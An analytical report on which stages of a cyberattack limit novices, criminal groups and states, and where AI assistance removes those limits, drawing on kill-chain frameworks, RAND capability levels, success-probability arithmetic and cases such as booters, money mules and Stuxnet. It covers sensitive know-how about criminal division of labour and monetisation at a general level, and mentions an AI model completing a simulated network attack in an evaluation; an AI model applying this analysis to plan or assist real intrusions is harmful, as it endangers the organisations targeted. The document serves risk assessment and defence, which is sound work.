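# Which stage of an attack limits novices, criminals and states, and where AI removes the limit

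## Attack stages, skill tiers and what it means for a stage to limit an attacker

A cyberattack is an attempt to enter, disrupt or steal from a computer system without its owner's permission. Most attacks have several stages. An attacker picks a target, finds a way in, secures continued access to the first machine, often moves on to others, and then carries out the attack's goal, such as copying files or locking them for ransom. Security specialists call this sequence an attack chain, or kill chain. The limiting stage, or bottleneck, is the one that most restricts what a given attacker can achieve against a given target.

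AI systems can now do part of the work at many of these stages. How much this helps attackers depends on which stage limits them and whether AI removes that limit. Help at the limiting stage can turn a failed attack into a successful one, while help with something an attacker could already do saves time.

Suppose three different attackers target a manufacturer with ordinary security. A beginner with a free week may get in with a leaked password and then have no idea what to do inside an unfamiliar network. A ransomware group (criminals who lock a victim's files and demand payment to release them) usually knows what to do there, but it has trouble reaching enough of the network before anyone notices, turning the ransom into money it can spend, and keeping its members out of prison. A foreign intelligence service has to stay undetected, perhaps for years, and steal the right documents, though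 it has no ransom to collect and little to fear from the victim's police. This is a rough sketch, but it shows that a defence that stops one of the three could leave the other two unaffected.

### Two ways of dividing an attack

The best-known attack chain comes from three analysts at the American defence company Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, borrowed the idea from US military targeting doctrine, which treats an engagement as a chain because a deficiency at any one step interrupts the whole. Their version, now a trademark as the Cyber Kill Chain, has seven stages:

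1. Reconnaissance: the attacker researches and selects targets.
2. Weaponization: the attacker joins malicious software to an exploit, meaning code that takes advantage of a flaw, in a form fit to send.
3. Delivery: the package reaches the victim's environment, for instance as an email attachment.
4. Exploitation: the attacker's code runs, through a software flaw or through a user's mistake.
5. Installation: the attacker plants a lasting way back in.
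6. Command and control: the infected machine opens a channel to the attacker, who can now work inside the network by hand.
7. Actions on objectives: the attacker steals, alters or destroys data, or moves on to other machines.

An attacker must get through every stage, so a defender can stop the attack by blocking any one of them. Hutchins and colleagues therefore concluded, unusually for the time, that well-resourced spies who come back month after month have no inherent advantage over defenders. They had these intruders in mind throughout, and the scheme is biased accordingly. Five of its seven stages deal with getting in and staying in. Nearly everything an intruder does afterwards falls into the seventh, including lateral movement, the step from the first compromised computer to others in the same network. The scheme is therefore too coarse for an attacker whose difficulties begin after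 entry.

MITRE, a non-profit American research organisation, maintains a finer division. It began ATT&CK in 2013 as a record of how advanced intruders behaved in Windows networks, and it draws mainly on public reports of real incidents. A "tactic" in ATT&CK is the attacker's goal at a given moment and a "technique" is a way of reaching it. MITRE lists these tactics for attacks on organisations' networks:

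| Tactic | What the attacker is trying to do |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Gather information for planning |
| Resource Development | Establish resources to support the operation |
| Initial Access | Get into the network |
| Execution | Run malicious code |
| Persistence | Keep the foothold |
| Privilege Escalation | Gain higher-level permissions |
| Stealth | Hide, and look like normal activity |
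| Defense Impairment | Break the security tools, so that defenders cannot see or trust what is happening |
| Credential Access | Steal account names and passwords |
| Discovery | Work out how the environment is laid out |
| Lateral Movement | Move through the environment |
| Collection | Gather the data of interest |
| Command and Control | Communicate with compromised systems |
| Exfiltration | Take the data out |
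| Impact | Manipulate, interrupt or destroy systems and data |

That makes fifteen tactics. MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment in April 2026, according to that month's *Updates*, so research from the years just before counts fourteen. MITRE's October 2026 *Updates* keep the fifteen and list 227 techniques under them.

MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* states that the tactics in the table are unordered and that a single intrusion may not involve all of them, because an attacker's goals change along the way. An intruder may look around one machine, steal a password there, use it to reach a second machine, and then start looking around again. Some goals, such as staying hidden, last for the whole operation. A tactic can therefore limit an attacker several times in one intrusion, or never be used.

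Both schemes cover little of what happens outside the victim's network, and money is the clearest example. ATT&CK's entry for it, *Financial Theft*, is one of more than two hundred techniques, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, files it under Impact. The entry covers taking money through ransomware extortion, email fraud and bank hacking, but not turning stolen assets into funds a criminal can use. MITRE staff and a group of banks and retailers had to add that step when they built a separate framework for fraud. *Fraud Fighters United with MITRE F3* (Cunningham, Sundar and Bergeron, 2026) describes two new tactics: Positioning, which is preparing accounts and data once inside, and Monetization, which is converting assets into usable value.

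Neither framework lists avoiding arrest as a stage. Stealth in ATT&CK means hiding from the victim's defenders, and a criminal who does that perfectly can still go to prison because of a careless payment. The omission is understandable, since defenders built these frameworks around what they can observe. But a study that scores AI only against the listed stages may miss the one that limits a criminal group.

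### Five levels of operation and three tiers of attacker

The most useful scale for comparing attackers comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (Sella Nevo and colleagues, 2024), a report by RAND, an American research organisation, on protecting advanced AI models from theft. The scale has five levels of operational capacity, OC1 to OC5, each with a rough upper bound on people, time and money. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints it in full. Three broader tiers are enough for most of the evidence on AI, and the last column shows which levels belong to each tier.

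| Level | People and time | Budget | Existing resources | Typical operations | Tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days | $1,000 | None | Hobbyists; untargeted mass attempts | Novices |
| OC2 | One broadly capable person, several weeks | $10,000 | Personal attack infrastructure | Lone professionals; low-priority work by capable groups | Mid-tier criminals |
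| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months | $1 million | Major attack infrastructure or, for insiders, access | Well-known criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Mid-tier criminals |
| OC4 | 100 people from several professions, a year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure; state help such as legal cover and intercepted communications | Many state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies | State actors |
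| OC5 | 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years | $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built up over decades | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | State actors |

The scale rates operations, and the actors it names are only examples. A skilled hacker who makes untargeted attempts on thousands of addresses is running an OC1 operation, even if that hacker could do more with patience. The leading cyber powers can mount OC4 operations more than a hundred times a year and reserve OC5 for a handful. A state service therefore does not use its full capability on every target, and a stage that limits it in a routine operation may not limit it in a priority one.

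The levels match the tiers least well at OC3. RAND put criminal syndicates and malicious insiders together there because defending against either takes a similar investment, although the two have little else in common. RAND asked experts how feasible 38 methods of attack were at each level, and a level's score for each method describes whichever actor in that level is best at it. A high OC3 score can therefore reflect what an employee with a badge could do and be a poor guide to what a ransomware group working from abroad could do.

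The evidence is weaker for the highest tiers. RAND's experts agreed much more closely about OC1 to OC3 than about OC4 and OC5, and many of the national security specialists among them reported that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public. Records that depend on published incidents, including ATT&CK, will therefore cover less of what states do than of what criminals do.

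### Three meanings of "limiting"

Writers on AI and hacking use "bottleneck" loosely, with at least three different meanings.

The limiting stage can mean the one that demands the most from the attacker. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses this meaning. It looks for stages that present significant hurdles and judges them by time, effort, knowledge and how easily the attacker can repeat the work. The group concedes that putting numbers on these is subjective and depends on context. The answer also depends on who the attacker is. In an example from RAND, a certain kind of flaw in the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop. A criminal who needs it once pays the full price. A state that keeps a stock of such tools and reuses them pays far less for each further attack, so the most expensive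 stage for the criminal may cost the state almost nothing.

The limiting stage can also mean the stage at which the attack is most likely to fail. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025), a study led from the research organisation SaferAI, breaks each attack into ATT&CK tactics and gives every tactic a probability of success. If all the stages must succeed, those probabilities multiply, so a low probability at one stage keeps the overall probability low. RAND's feasibility scores are also rough likelihoods of success, but they depend on whether the target has the weakness a method needs, whether the attacker can exploit it, and whether the attacker is willing to go ahead given the cost and the risk. In most cases the experts assumed an average technology company with only basic protection, and the stage most likely to fail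 could well be different against a harder target.

In the third meaning, a stage limits an attacker who can neither buy it nor skip it. Criminal markets sell much of what an attack requires, so a group that lacks the skill for a stage may still be able to pay to get past it. Some things are not for sale, such as the legal cover that RAND counts among the resources of OC4 and OC5, which bears directly on the risk of arrest. RAND's experts also judged eight of the 38 methods of attack probably infeasible at OC1 to OC3 and feasible for states. Those methods matter most as ways to skip a stage. RAND's full list includes methods other than hacking, such as bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job at the target, and an intelligence service that has recruited an employee may not need to break in. The stages an attacker can't skip therefore differ by tier.

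In a series of attacks that Hutchins and colleagues use as an illustration, the most demanding stage, the stage that failed and the stage without a substitute were all different. One group of intruders tried the same organisation three times in seven months. In December it used a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to those who could fix it. Finding one can take months of expert research, so exploitation was very likely the most demanding stage. The attack failed at delivery, which the defenders blocked, and the blocked package revealed the zero-day to them. In March the intruders changed the packaging and the delivery and got past those defences, but they used the same exploit again. At least one defence worked against them on each of the three occasions. If they had bought a way into the network, they would not have needed to get through exploitation and delivery. They would still have had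 to find and remove the particular documents they wanted, and they could not have bought a substitute for that search, because no seller knew the network as well as its owner did.

An AI system that made zero-days easy to obtain would have saved these intruders a great deal of work in December but got them no further. A finding that AI "helps at the bottleneck" therefore means little unless we know which kind of bottleneck it means. If AI reduces the work at the stage that takes the most money and time, attackers can spend what they save on other attempts. If it improves the odds at the stage where attacks usually fail, more attacks succeed from the same number of tries. AI brings in new attackers only if it replaces something they could not otherwise obtain, and that is probably the most serious of the three effects for public safety.

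### Two kinds of uplift

Researchers call the help that AI gives "uplift". It is relative to what an attacker could do without AI, using search engines, manuals, ready-made tools and perhaps colleagues. The International AI Safety Report, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), describes uplift studies as comparing how well people do a task with an AI system to how well they do it with a relevant baseline, such as internet access alone. A model that explains what any textbook explains may therefore be useful to an attacker but provide almost no uplift.

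Capability uplift lets an attacker succeed at something previously out of reach, while volume uplift lets them make more attempts, or faster ones, at something they could already do. Rodriguez and colleagues make the same distinction but call the second kind "throughput uplift". Murray and colleagues use three terms: "volume uplift" is an increase in the number of attacks an attacker can launch, "efficacy uplift" is a higher probability that an attack succeeds, and "target uplift" is the ability to go after larger, more valuable and better defended victims. Target uplift is clearly capability uplift. Efficacy uplift is harder to classify. A group whose success rate rises from 20 to 30 percent has become better at something it could already do, but a rise from almost zero to 10 percent amounts to a new capability.

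Volume uplift and capability uplift can look alike to victims. An attacker with a 1 percent chance of success per attempt who makes a hundred independent attempts has about a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once. If AI makes those attempts take almost no money or effort, an unskilled attacker becomes a real danger without having learned anything. But if an attacker has no chance of completing a stage, more attempts don't help, so volume uplift has no effect until capability uplift gives the attacker some chance.

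The type of uplift also affects which tier gains most. Volume uplift is most useful to people who already have a working method, so it favours criminals and states over novices. Capability uplift could help any tier, and novices have the most stages they cannot yet complete. On biological and chemical weapons, Bengio and colleagues report a continuing debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or mainly enables people with little prior knowledge. Researchers who study cyberattacks disagree about the same question, but they have many more incidents and experiments to test it with.

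## How one stage can cap the success of a whole attack

When every stage of an attack must succeed, the probabilities of the stages multiply, as in the models by Murray and colleagues. Let p₁ be the probability that the attacker gets through the first stage, p₂ the probability of getting through the second given success at the first, p₃ the probability of getting through the third given success at the first two, and so on. For five stages, the probability of overall success is

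P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄ × p₅

The formula holds exactly because each probability assumes the earlier stages were passed. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) point out in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that it is the chain rule of probability, which does not require the stages to be independent.

An attack must succeed at every stage, so each further stage lowers its chance of success or leaves it unchanged. The attack therefore can't be more likely to succeed than its least likely stage. Someone with a 10 percent chance of moving through a company's network has at most a 10 percent chance of robbing the company, however good they are at everything else.

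The same arithmetic limits what help at a single stage can achieve. If a stage succeeds with probability p, and R is the product of the other stages' probabilities, the whole attack succeeds with probability P = p × R. A perfect tool for that stage raises p to 1 and P to R, which multiplies overall success by 1/p. Perfect help at a stage that works half the time at most doubles the success rate, while at a stage that works one time in ten it can multiply the rate by ten. After that, overall success still can't exceed the lowest of the remaining probabilities.

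This bound assumes that the tool doesn't change the probabilities of success at the other stages, which may not be true. An AI that draws attention when it breaks in could make the later stages harder, and one that finds an administrator's password could make them easier.

Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) apply similar reasoning in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*. To save their experts some work, they do not ask them how much AI would help with cyberattack steps that already succeed more than 85 percent of the time. Raising the success rate of such a step to 100 percent would multiply the overall success rate by less than 1.18.

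The number of stages matters as well as their difficulty. *Who Should We Fear More*, which presents a mathematical model of biological threats, concludes that when steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one is the main limit on an actor. In the same model, weaker actors quickly overtake stronger ones as the likely source of an event as the number of necessary steps falls, partly because there are many more of them. A stronger attacker's advantage also compounds with each stage. An attacker with a 0.9 chance of success at every stage is about 19 times as likely to complete five stages as one with a 0.5 chance, but only about three times as likely to complete two. An AI system that takes over whole stages could therefore narrow the gap between tiers even if nobody's skills improve.

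### A worked example

The probabilities in this table are invented. They describe three attackers who each make one attempt on the same ordinary company. The AI raises the probability for each of the first four stages to 0.9 wherever it was lower, and leaves the last unchanged.

| Stage | Novice | Criminal group | State service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | 0.9 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Preparing | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.95 |
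| Getting in | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| Moving inside | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Turning access into the goal | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 |
| **Whole attack, without AI** | 0.18% | 9.6% | 32% |
| **Whole attack, with AI** | 13% | 21% | 32% |
| **Success multiplied by** | 73 | 2.2 | 1 |

The novice's 73-fold gain is the product of a 1.8-fold gain in preparing, a 4.5-fold gain in getting in and a 9-fold gain in moving inside. Help only with moving inside, the novice's worst stage, would still leave the novice's success rate below 2 percent. The state service gains nothing because it was already at 0.9 or better on all four stages.

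With AI, the last stage limits all three attackers. It already limited the criminals and the state, but moving inside used to limit the novice. Perfecting the first four stages would now multiply the novice's success by only about 1.5, while perfecting the last would multiply it by 5.

AI raises the novice's chance of success per attempt by about 13 percentage points and the criminal group's by about 11, although the novice's gain looks much larger when expressed as a multiplier. It may matter more that the novice with AI now succeeds more often than the criminal group did without it.

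### Ways around a weak stage

The simplest way for an attacker to overcome a low probability of success at a stage is to try again. If each try succeeds independently with probability p, at least one of n tries succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, so the novice's 0.2 chance of getting in becomes 0.89 after ten tries. That is almost as much as the AI provided in the example. Trying again is easy when it means sending another email, but inside a network one failed attempt may alert the defenders and end the attack. Tries also tend to fail for the same reason. A filter that blocks the first email will probably block nine more like it, in which case ten tries are only slightly more likely to succeed than one.

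Having a second route through a stage also raises the attacker's chance of success. An attacker with a 30 percent chance of deceiving an employee and a 40 percent chance of exploiting a software flaw has a 58 percent chance of getting in, again if the two are independent. In general, the chance of success is 1 minus the product of the chances that each route fails. A model that gives such a stage the probability of a single route makes the attack look harder than it is, as Anterola and colleagues warn, so an apparent bottleneck may protect less than the model implies. Sometimes, though, taking one route rules out the others. Murray and colleagues give the example of a thief who could copy data out over the network or through an insider but can't do both without risking exposure. The chance of getting through the stage is then just the chance that the chosen route works.

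Criminals can also pay a specialist. In *Machine Speed is a lie* (2026), MalwareTech, the security researcher who stopped the WannaCry ransomware worm in 2017, lists malicious software, phishing, developers and access to corporate networks among the services on sale. In the product model, a purchase replaces the buyer's probability of success at a stage with the seller's. If the novice in the table buys reliable tools and a working way in, the probabilities for the second and third stages rise to about 1, and the overall probability rises tenfold, to 1.8 percent. Moving inside is still the limiting stage. AI help with preparing or getting in would now add almost nothing to the novice's chances, though it might save some money.

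MalwareTech doubts that AI would even save criminals money, arguing that these services are cheaper and more effective than anything criminals could maintain themselves with AI. That may not remain true, because the price and quality of AI change quickly. When attackers can buy a stage of an attack, AI helps them only to the extent that it improves on what the market already offers.

Prices can also be a clue to where the limit lies. *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, an article on the economics of online crime, examines the theft of bank passwords. Banks can reverse most transfers when they discover fraud, so a thief needs a "money mule", a person who accepts the stolen money and sends it on in a form that nobody can reverse. Each mule can be used only once or twice. The article concludes that recruiting mules, rather than stealing passwords, limits this business, which would explain reports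 that stolen credentials sell for fractions of a penny on the dollar. A tool that stole twice as many passwords would therefore have been worth very little to these thieves. Ransomware has since given criminals another way to turn access into money, so the mule shortage need not limit every group today.

### When failures go together

The product rule is exact only if each probability is conditional on passing the earlier stages. Analysts often have only an average success rate for each stage, and multiplying these averages can give a badly wrong result. Suppose 100 people attempt a two-stage attack and 20 percent can pass each stage. If ability at one stage is unrelated to ability at the other, about four people pass both. If the same 20 people can pass each stage, all 20 pass both. Separate estimates for each tier reduce this error, but skill also varies a lot within a tier. Murray and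 colleagues suggest including a shared cause, such as the attacker's skill, as a separate variable that influences several stages.

The product of an attack's stage probabilities can rarely be compared with a measurement of the whole attack, but Anterola and colleagues have both figures. Their stage probabilities for a capable criminal group taking over a company's network multiply to 0.084. In a test that they treat as measuring the same quantity, Claude Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic announced in April 2026, completed a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network in six of ten runs, or 0.60. They leave the sevenfold gap as an open question.

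Chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the product and the test result. Ten runs is a small sample, but the low end of the 95 percent confidence interval for the success rate is about 0.26, three times the product. The test was easier than a real attack because the network had no active defenders and the entry point was set in advance, but treating entry as certain raises the product only to 0.14. The group also took its stage estimates from a model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms. Errors in those estimates compound when they are multiplied. If seven estimates are each a quarter too low, their product is less than a seventh of the correct value. Products like this are probably more useful for finding the stage that deserves attention than for predicting how often attacks succeed.

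### When volume makes up for poor odds

Making many attempts compensates for poor odds only if each attempt is cheap enough. For a criminal who wants money, the average gain per attempt, failures included, has to exceed the average cost. Suppose a successful attack on the company in the table is worth $10,000. The novice then breaks even at a cost of $18 per attempt without AI and about $1,300 with it. Better odds therefore make more targets worth attacking, even if attempts cost the same.

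*Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* separates attacks whose cost hardly grows with the number of victims, such as mass phishing, from those that need some work on every target. Most types of attack are in the second group, and a single stage that needs work on each target puts an attack there. Attacking many targets is then expensive, and choosing a target can become the limiting stage. If one potential victim in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable victims than among the rest. The worked example gives the novice 0.9 for choosing a target, which would be far too high for that kind of crime.

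A stage that needs a person also caps the number of attacks, however likely that stage is to succeed. If AI lets a group break into a hundred networks a week but the group can negotiate with only five victims, it can profit from the other 95 only by selling access to another group. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that human labour generally limited attacks before AI, because most stages needed skilled people and there were far fewer trained attackers than vulnerable companies. They expect AI to remove that limit and greatly increase the number of attacks.

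MalwareTech describes the same division of labour in ransomware, with entry often automated and the work inside the network mostly done by hand, but argues that an ordinary script could probably do that work too. The usual paths through a network vary little, and criminals have not written such a script because they already succeed often enough. If that is right, the manual work was not limiting these groups, and automating it with AI may produce fewer extra attacks than Murphy and Stone expect. Automation would still matter to people who could not do that work at all.

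### Why the limit depends on the target

A stage's probability depends on both the attacker and the target. In the worked example, AI didn't improve the state service's chance of success because the service could already get into an ordinary company easily. If the same service attacked a well-defended organisation, where its chance of getting in was 0.2 instead of 0.95, and everything else stayed the same, getting in would become its limiting stage. Its overall chance of success would fall from 32 to about 7 percent. An AI that raised its chance of getting in to 0.9 would then multiply its overall chance of success by 4.5.

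Anterola and colleagues put the chance of initial access at 0.60 for capable criminals taking over a company's network, 0.20 for more advanced attackers using zero-days against hardened organisations, and 0.10 for states attempting a compromise on a national scale. The better attackers have lower odds of getting in because they choose harder targets. Once inside, their chance of lateral movement is higher, rising from 0.65 to 0.75 and then 0.80. The figures for criminals come from the same model of ransomware attacks on smaller firms, and the others are the researchers' own illustrative guesses. These estimates are rough, but they show why a ranking of stages for "states" or "criminals" means little without a description of the victim.

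Organizations at the other extreme run old software and neglect basic security. Murphy and Stone call them "trailing-edge organizations" and cite UK government figures showing that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and only 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which asks for a second proof of identity besides the password. The American credit agency Equifax was large and had its own security staff, but in 2017 it missed one old system when it fixed a publicly announced flaw. Two months later, intruders working for the Chinese state began their attack through that system, and they took records on about 148 million people. They did not need a zero-day, and a much weaker group could probably have got in the same way.

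The 1/p bound means AI can do little to improve the odds of getting into such a target. Murphy and Stone think most of these organisations have been safe because nobody tried to attack them. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), a Microsoft report, gives an economic reason: a mass attack has to be profitable on average across everyone it reaches, so many people with obvious weaknesses escape harm. If attempts became cheaper, targets would lose some of that protection even if attackers became no more skilled.

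How much speed helps an attacker also depends on the target. The security company CrowdStrike, whose figures MalwareTech cites, found that criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from their first foothold to another machine or to higher-level access. Many organisations need days to contain an intrusion, even when their software alerts them immediately. Attackers gain almost nothing by moving faster against them at this stage, because they were already getting through. But if a company can shut an intruder out in ten minutes, an AI that cuts the 29 minutes to five could turn a likely failure into a likely success.

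## What held back novices, criminals and states before AI

The data on real attackers is less precise than the figures in the worked example, but criminologists, economists and security scholars have studied what held back each tier before AI. Attackers often lacked someone to do dull maintenance work, an account for moving stolen money, or detailed knowledge of a particular target. Writing malicious code was seldom a lasting obstacle, because they could copy, buy or reuse it.

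### What beginners bought and where they stalled

The easiest attack for a beginner to buy was a denial-of-service attack, which floods a website or a home internet connection with traffic until it stops working. "Booter" sites have sold these attacks since at least 2005, mostly by subscription. The 2015 study *Stress Testing the Booters* describes thousands of malicious customers and hundreds of thousands of attacks a year. Many customers wanted to knock an opponent out of an online game. *Cybercrime is (often) boring*, by Collier, Clayton and colleagues, reports that customers needed no technical skill, but that booter operators still had to provide support, partly for people who could not work out how to use the site.

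A booter carries out nearly the whole attack for the customer, who only chooses the victim and pays. But it sells only one kind of attack, flooding a website with traffic, which gives the customer no access to the victim's network and nothing to steal. Booters therefore let novices make far more attacks without making them much more capable of the intrusions that criminals and states carry out.

Beginners who wanted more than this had to buy tools, and they faced what Collier and colleagues describe as barriers of skill, trust and funding. A buyer had to find an honest seller in a community full of swindlers, pay for a kit that was often expensive, get it to work (the only technical step), and then turn whatever it stole into cash.

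The history of Zeus, a program for stealing bank logins, gives some idea of how much that technical problem mattered. From 2007 criminals could buy a copy for several thousand dollars, but they had to adapt it to each bank they wanted to attack and find their own way of getting it onto victims' computers. When the source code leaked, anyone could get Zeus for free. The market for copies collapsed, and sellers began charging a monthly fee to set it up and maintain it instead. Since customers kept paying after the program became free, its price can't have been all that held them back. Many evidently could not or did not want to run it themselves.

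Other people who showed an interest in hacking probably never bought a tool. Hack Forums has long been the most popular meeting place for low-level offenders, although most of its members have no provable involvement in crime. *Assessing the Aftermath* (2025), a study of booters after a police takedown, reports that the forum has shifted from technical subjects towards get-rich-quick schemes, Ponzi scams and currency trading. Beginners may have settled for schemes that need less skill, or different people may have joined the forum.

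Researchers know more about why people stopped running criminal services than about why customers stopped using them. Collier and colleagues, of the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, carried out eleven interviews with people who ran booters and searched an archive of more than 70 million posts from 25 forums and chat channels. Their interviewees spent most of their time on upkeep, such as renting servers, moving them when a hosting company threw them out, and answering complaints. Few competent people would do this work, and a booter could quickly lose its reputation when one of them left. *Cybercrime is (still) (often) boring*, a summary on the researchers' blog, Light Blue Touchpaper, describes burnout as a far more common way out of cybercrime than the justice system.

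The interviewers found their interviewees through the booters' own websites and chat channels. They would have missed a teenager who paid for one month, got bored and left, so why most beginners quit is still partly guesswork.

### How criminals divided the work

Some low-level hackers made money from the one stage of an attack they were good at. *Getting Bored of Cyberwar* (2022), a study of minor offenders in the Russia-Ukraine conflict, draws on interviews with members of two teams that defaced websites, mostly through automated attacks on no particular target. One interviewee reported making $5,000 in a month from selling databases and remote access to other people's servers. The researchers found little evidence that either team had ever pursued a chosen victim for long, but a buyer could use the purchased access to do so.

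Ransomware services divide the work further. A core group writes the software and usually runs the payment site, and "affiliates" use both to attack victims in return for a share of the ransom. An affiliate who also buys access to a victim's network can skip most of the work of preparing and breaking in, but still has to move through the network. Someone also has to negotiate, collect and launder the ransom.

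They all have to trust one another as well, which is difficult among criminals. Forums eased that problem with reputation systems and with escrow, in which a third party holds the payment until the buyer has received the goods. The forums also depended on tedious work by moderators. Collier and colleagues observe that forums without moderators tend to fill with spam or break up over quarrels, and that some moderators did the job for around $20 a month.

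### Why moving money was harder than stealing it

Researchers have traced the money more thoroughly in spam than in any other part of cybercrime. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) set out to identify everything a spammer needs to make a sale, from sending the message to delivering the goods. They collected three months of data from sources including spam feeds and captured botnets (networks of hijacked computers). According to Softpedia (2011), the data included a billion messages, which the team narrowed to about 300 million advertising pharmaceuticals, replica goods or counterfeit software. The researchers then made more than 100 purchases to find out who handled the payments and deliveries (Dark Reading, *3 Banks Service Majority Of Spam-Driven Sales*).

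Three banks, in Azerbaijan, St Kitts and Nevis, and Latvia, processed payments for 95 percent of the spam that advertised products, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011). The Azerbaijani bank handled over 60 percent of the researchers' own purchases, according to the project's page at ICIR, an internet research centre in Berkeley.

This concentration alone does not prove that banks limited the spammers. They might have used the three banks for convenience and been able to replace them with others. Virus Bulletin doubted that closing the three banks would end spam, since spammers had recovered from major disruptions before and much spam does not sell goods directly. But it also reported that spammers rarely switched banks because of the costs, which is better evidence that banks limited them. A lost bank was harder to replace than a blocked web address,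 which a spammer can usually replace quickly.

Bank fraud was similarly limited by the shortage of money mules described earlier. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?*, trace the need for mules to Regulation E, a US rule which guarantees that consumers get their money back when someone steals their bank passwords. Mules often believe the job is genuine. When the bank discovers the fraud, it takes back the transfer to the mule, who has already sent the money on and so bears the loss instead of the account holder.

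*Phishing and Money Mules*, by the same two researchers, also concludes that mules were scarcer than passwords. This conclusion depends on American consumer protection, so it may hold less well for companies, or in countries where banks refund victims less readily.

Cryptocurrency removed part of this difficulty. A ransomware victim who pays in bitcoin sends the money personally, and no bank can reverse the transfer, so the criminal no longer needs a mule to make the payment final. Cryptocurrency helped thieves with stolen bank passwords less, because the money they steal still starts in an account the bank controls.

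A ransomware group still has to turn bitcoin into ordinary money without identifying its members, and a public ledger records every transfer. In 2021 the US Justice Department recovered most of the bitcoin that Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, had paid in ransom. Collier and colleagues mention cash-out services advertised on chat platforms, so some criminals evidently preferred to pay a specialist. Cryptocurrency seems to have moved the limit from making a payment irreversible to laundering it and avoiding arrest, although the evidence for this is weaker than for spam and money mules.

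Infecting many victims did not guarantee an income either. The WannaCry worm disrupted organisations around the world in 2017, including Britain's National Health Service, yet the North Korean state hackers behind it made very little money. Max Smeets, who studies cyber conflict at ETH Zurich, blamed technical problems and poor development when interviewed on the podcast Hear This Idea (*Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*).

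The Colonial group, by contrast, caused enormous disruption without completing the hardest technical stage. Smeets recounts that it got into the company's billing system but never reached the equipment that runs the pipeline. The company shut the pipeline down itself because it could no longer bill anyone and feared the malware would spread.

### What Stuxnet cost

A state that wants to sabotage a pipeline or a power station usually needs a particular effect on a particular target, and it can't count on the owner to switch it off. The best-studied case is Stuxnet, a program that damaged centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant in Natanz. Most accounts attribute it to the United States and Israel. *The Subversive Trilemma* (Maschmeyer, 2021) cites forensic evidence that it took about five years to develop. A Belarusian antivirus firm discovered it in June 2010, after it had spread, apparently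 by accident, far beyond the plant.

In *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense*, Slayton (2017) used Stuxnet to test the common belief that attacking is cheaper than defending. She defines the balance between offense and defense as the attacker's benefit minus cost, compared with the defender's. She concludes that the attackers probably spent far more than Iran did, and that they set the nuclear programme back by less than three months. But both sides valued the programme's fate so highly that the benefits they saw greatly exceeded what they spent.

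Skilled people, more than technology, accounted for most of what the Stuxnet operation cost both the attackers and the defenders. The attackers' main expense was intelligence. They had to know details such as exactly how the plant controlled the pressure in its centrifuges, which engineers do not generally keep on a computer. Much of what engineers know is tacit knowledge, meaning skill gained by practice that is hard to pass on in writing. Collecting such information takes spies on the ground. A Dutch agent posed as a mechanic, and the attackers built a replica of part of the plant to test their code, using centrifuges that had belonged to Gaddafi's Libya. A lack of tacit knowledge also held back several biological weapons programmes.

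Published estimates of Stuxnet's total cost differ widely. Langner, a German security firm that analysed the program, put development at around $10 million and expected a delay of about two years. Costin Raiu of the security company Kaspersky put development at about $100 million, according to IBTimes UK's *Cost of Developing Cyber Weapons Drops from $100M Stuxnet to $10K IceFog*. The lower cost and longer delay imply about $400,000 per month of delay. The higher cost and Slayton's shorter delay imply more than $33 million per month, roughly eighty times as much. Whether Stuxnet shows that sabotage is cheap or expensive therefore depends heavily on which estimates are used.

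Much of the expense was also voluntary, because the attackers wanted the damage to look like the result of unreliable equipment. In an essay quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on Stuxnet* (2013), the firm's founder, Ralph Langner, estimated that well over half of the development cost went into hiding the attack. This is compatible with Slayton's emphasis on intelligence, because Langner was counting only development, and faking a plausible breakdown requires knowing how the machines normally behave.

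The Stuxnet case may not generalise far. Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, calls it a likely outlier and objects that Slayton gives no social-scientific reason for choosing it. The plant was isolated from outside networks, which made it an unusually hard target. Stuxnet's cost is a poor guide to the cost of stealing documents, which can be much lower. The $10,000 in the IBTimes headline refers to IceFog, an espionage program, and Slayton herself considers breaking into information systems easy and fairly cheap.

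### People and permission

Over 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, yet relatively few have carried out attacks with one. Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, divides what a command needs into people, exploits, tools, infrastructure and organisation, and puts people first. Besides hackers, a command needs linguists, lawyers, analysts who know the target country, and strategists who can say what an attack is supposed to achieve. It also needs somewhere to test its tools. Smeets quotes the security expert Dan Geer, who thinks that predicting what a tool will run into, and coping with it, is harder than finding a flaw to exploit.

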